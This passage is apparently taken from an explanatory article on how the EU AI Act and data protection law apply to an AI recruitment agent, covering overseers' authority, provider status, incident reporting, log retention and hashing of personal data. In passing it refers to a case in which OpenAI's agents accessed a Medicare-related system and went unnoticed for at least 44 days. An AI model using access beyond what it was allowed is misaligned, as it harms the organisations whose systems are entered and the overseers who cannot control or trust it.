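Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior assistant who can watch the agent but needs a manager's permission to stop it would probably lack the necessary authority.

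EU data protection law separately gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. A job rejection can be such a decision, so an employer that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act may still need a recruiter to take a real part in rejections.

### When the customer connects the tools

The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer, as long as the employer uses the agent as the vendor planned. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

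The Act doesn't say whether connecting a tool counts. The following answers are inferences from its definitions:

| What the employer does | Likely provider | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connects a professional register that the vendor had approved | Vendor | The vendor planned for this change |
| Connects a service that searches applicants' social media | Employer, if this affects compliance | The vendor never assessed the new data or its effect on accuracy |
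| Uses a general office assistant to screen applicants | Employer, if the vendor didn't intend this use | The new purpose makes the system high-risk |

The last case is disputed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says vendors should ask what customers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. By that test, the vendor of the office assistant might already be providing a high-risk system. Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft treats the intended purpose as decisive. This is closer to the Act's definitions, which distinguish the provider's intended purpose from foreseeable misuse. But the intended purpose depends partly on sales materials, so a vendor that advertises its assistant for shortlisting candidates couldn't later deny intending that use.

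An employer that becomes a provider has to put the system through a conformity assessment, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, in addition to doing extra logging. An HR department that has just connected one new tool is unlikely to expect these duties.

The original vendor must help by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving technical access, and under the July amendment it can be fined if it doesn't. However, a vendor is exempt if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors of general office assistants will probably include this prohibition in their terms.

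A provider must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of tools it builds into a high-risk system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, so the developer of a free, open-source MCP server does not have to give the provider this help.

*Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 implicitly assumes a central provider, whereas a person who runs an agent on their own computer may be provider, deployer and overseer at once. Deployers' duties don't apply to purely personal use, but a self-employed recruiter could be in this position and would then keep the only log of her own conduct.

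The provider's identity also affects which authority can hold it to account. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent. Otherwise a national authority normally does. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to preserve data. It can enforce compliance with penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Hugging Face and the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had no such powers.

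### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims for such a breach, so even one discriminatory rejection might qualify.

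If the employer identifies such an incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authorities. The vendor must file its own report under Article 73, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) accompanied guidance on applying this duty. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, that guidance is a draft and explains how to assess causation and when a provider becomes aware of an incident.

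The Article 73 reporting deadline starts with awareness, so it doesn't help while nobody notices the problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of its agents' access. Article 73 also requires a report to the authorities but not to the organisation whose system an agent has entered, so a similar victim in Europe might still have to wait for notice.

### Which logs have to last six months

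Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the employer to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Two years after a rejection, an investigator might therefore be able to find out how the agent was designed, but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

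These two articles require each company to keep only the logs under its control. They don't bind the company that trained the underlying model if it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment agent, even if it holds copies of the agent's prompts and responses. They also don't require the organisations that run the outside databases to keep their access logs.

Suppose the model company deletes its copies after 30 days, the agent sends a rejection on 1 March, and the applicant complains on 20 May. The copies were gone by the end of March, so if the vendor relied on them and logged only tool calls, nobody can see what was in the prompt. The vendor may have complied with the six-month rule for the records it controlled and still have lost the most useful evidence.

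Model companies' retention periods can vary by product and contract, so the vendor should check the terms for the service it uses. Having the harness save the prompts and responses is safer. The employer should also arrange access to these records, because it may lose them if it changes vendors.

### Full logs and data protection

Saving everything also creates a problem under EU data protection law, which requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The recruitment agent's prompts contain CVs, database results and perhaps a sentence about an applicant's illness. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force and allows it to override the six-month minimum.

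The employer therefore can't justify storing every prompt just by citing Article 12, which doesn't require logs to contain full text. The employer has to explain why it needs each kind of data. A sentence about illness may be necessary evidence if the applicant alleges discrimination, but there is no obvious reason to copy her home address into every log entry.

A hash can replace some of this data, but an ordinary hash provides weak protection for information that is easy to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer can hash every one almost instantly and find the match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so people without the key can't test their guesses. The employer can still link entries about the same applicant or check whether a CV is the one the agent read.

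However, keyed hashes generally remain personal data for an employer that holds the key, and they can't replace the original text in an investigation. If the employer uses a different key for each applicant, it can destroy an applicant's key when it deletes their file. The hash chain stays intact, but nobody can then check what the deleted text said.

Redacting names and other details before storing a log reduces the harm if someone steals it, but an applicant's job history may still identify her. Redaction can also remove evidence an auditor needs. If the employer deletes every reference to ethnicity, the auditor will find it much harder to tell whether the agent discriminates by ethnicity.

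The July amendment partly addresses this problem. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also can't let other parties access it. This protects applicants but may prevent an outside auditor from repeating the employer's test for bias.

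Restricted storage, the compromise suggested earlier for Aegis, keeps the full prompts available as evidence. Even if the employer required two people to open the store together, someone could still steal or misuse the personal data in it, so the employer needs a deletion date. If the prompts are part of the log that Article 12 requires, the employer normally has to keep them for at least six months. If an applicant complains before the deletion date, the employer should keep the relevant prompts until the dispute is over and delete the rest on schedule.
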